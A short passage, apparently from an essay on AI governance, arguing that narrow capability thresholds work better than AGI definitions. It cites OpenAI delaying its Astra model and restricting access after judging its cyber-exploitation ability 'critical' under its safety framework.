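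Narrower thresholds have worked better. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI judged that the model could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected computer systems, an ability its safety framework classes as "critical". The company delayed the release for more tests and limited the most dangerous functions to a small group of trusted users. It had written down beforehand the ability and what would follow if a model reached it, and it did not have to decide whether Astra was AGI.
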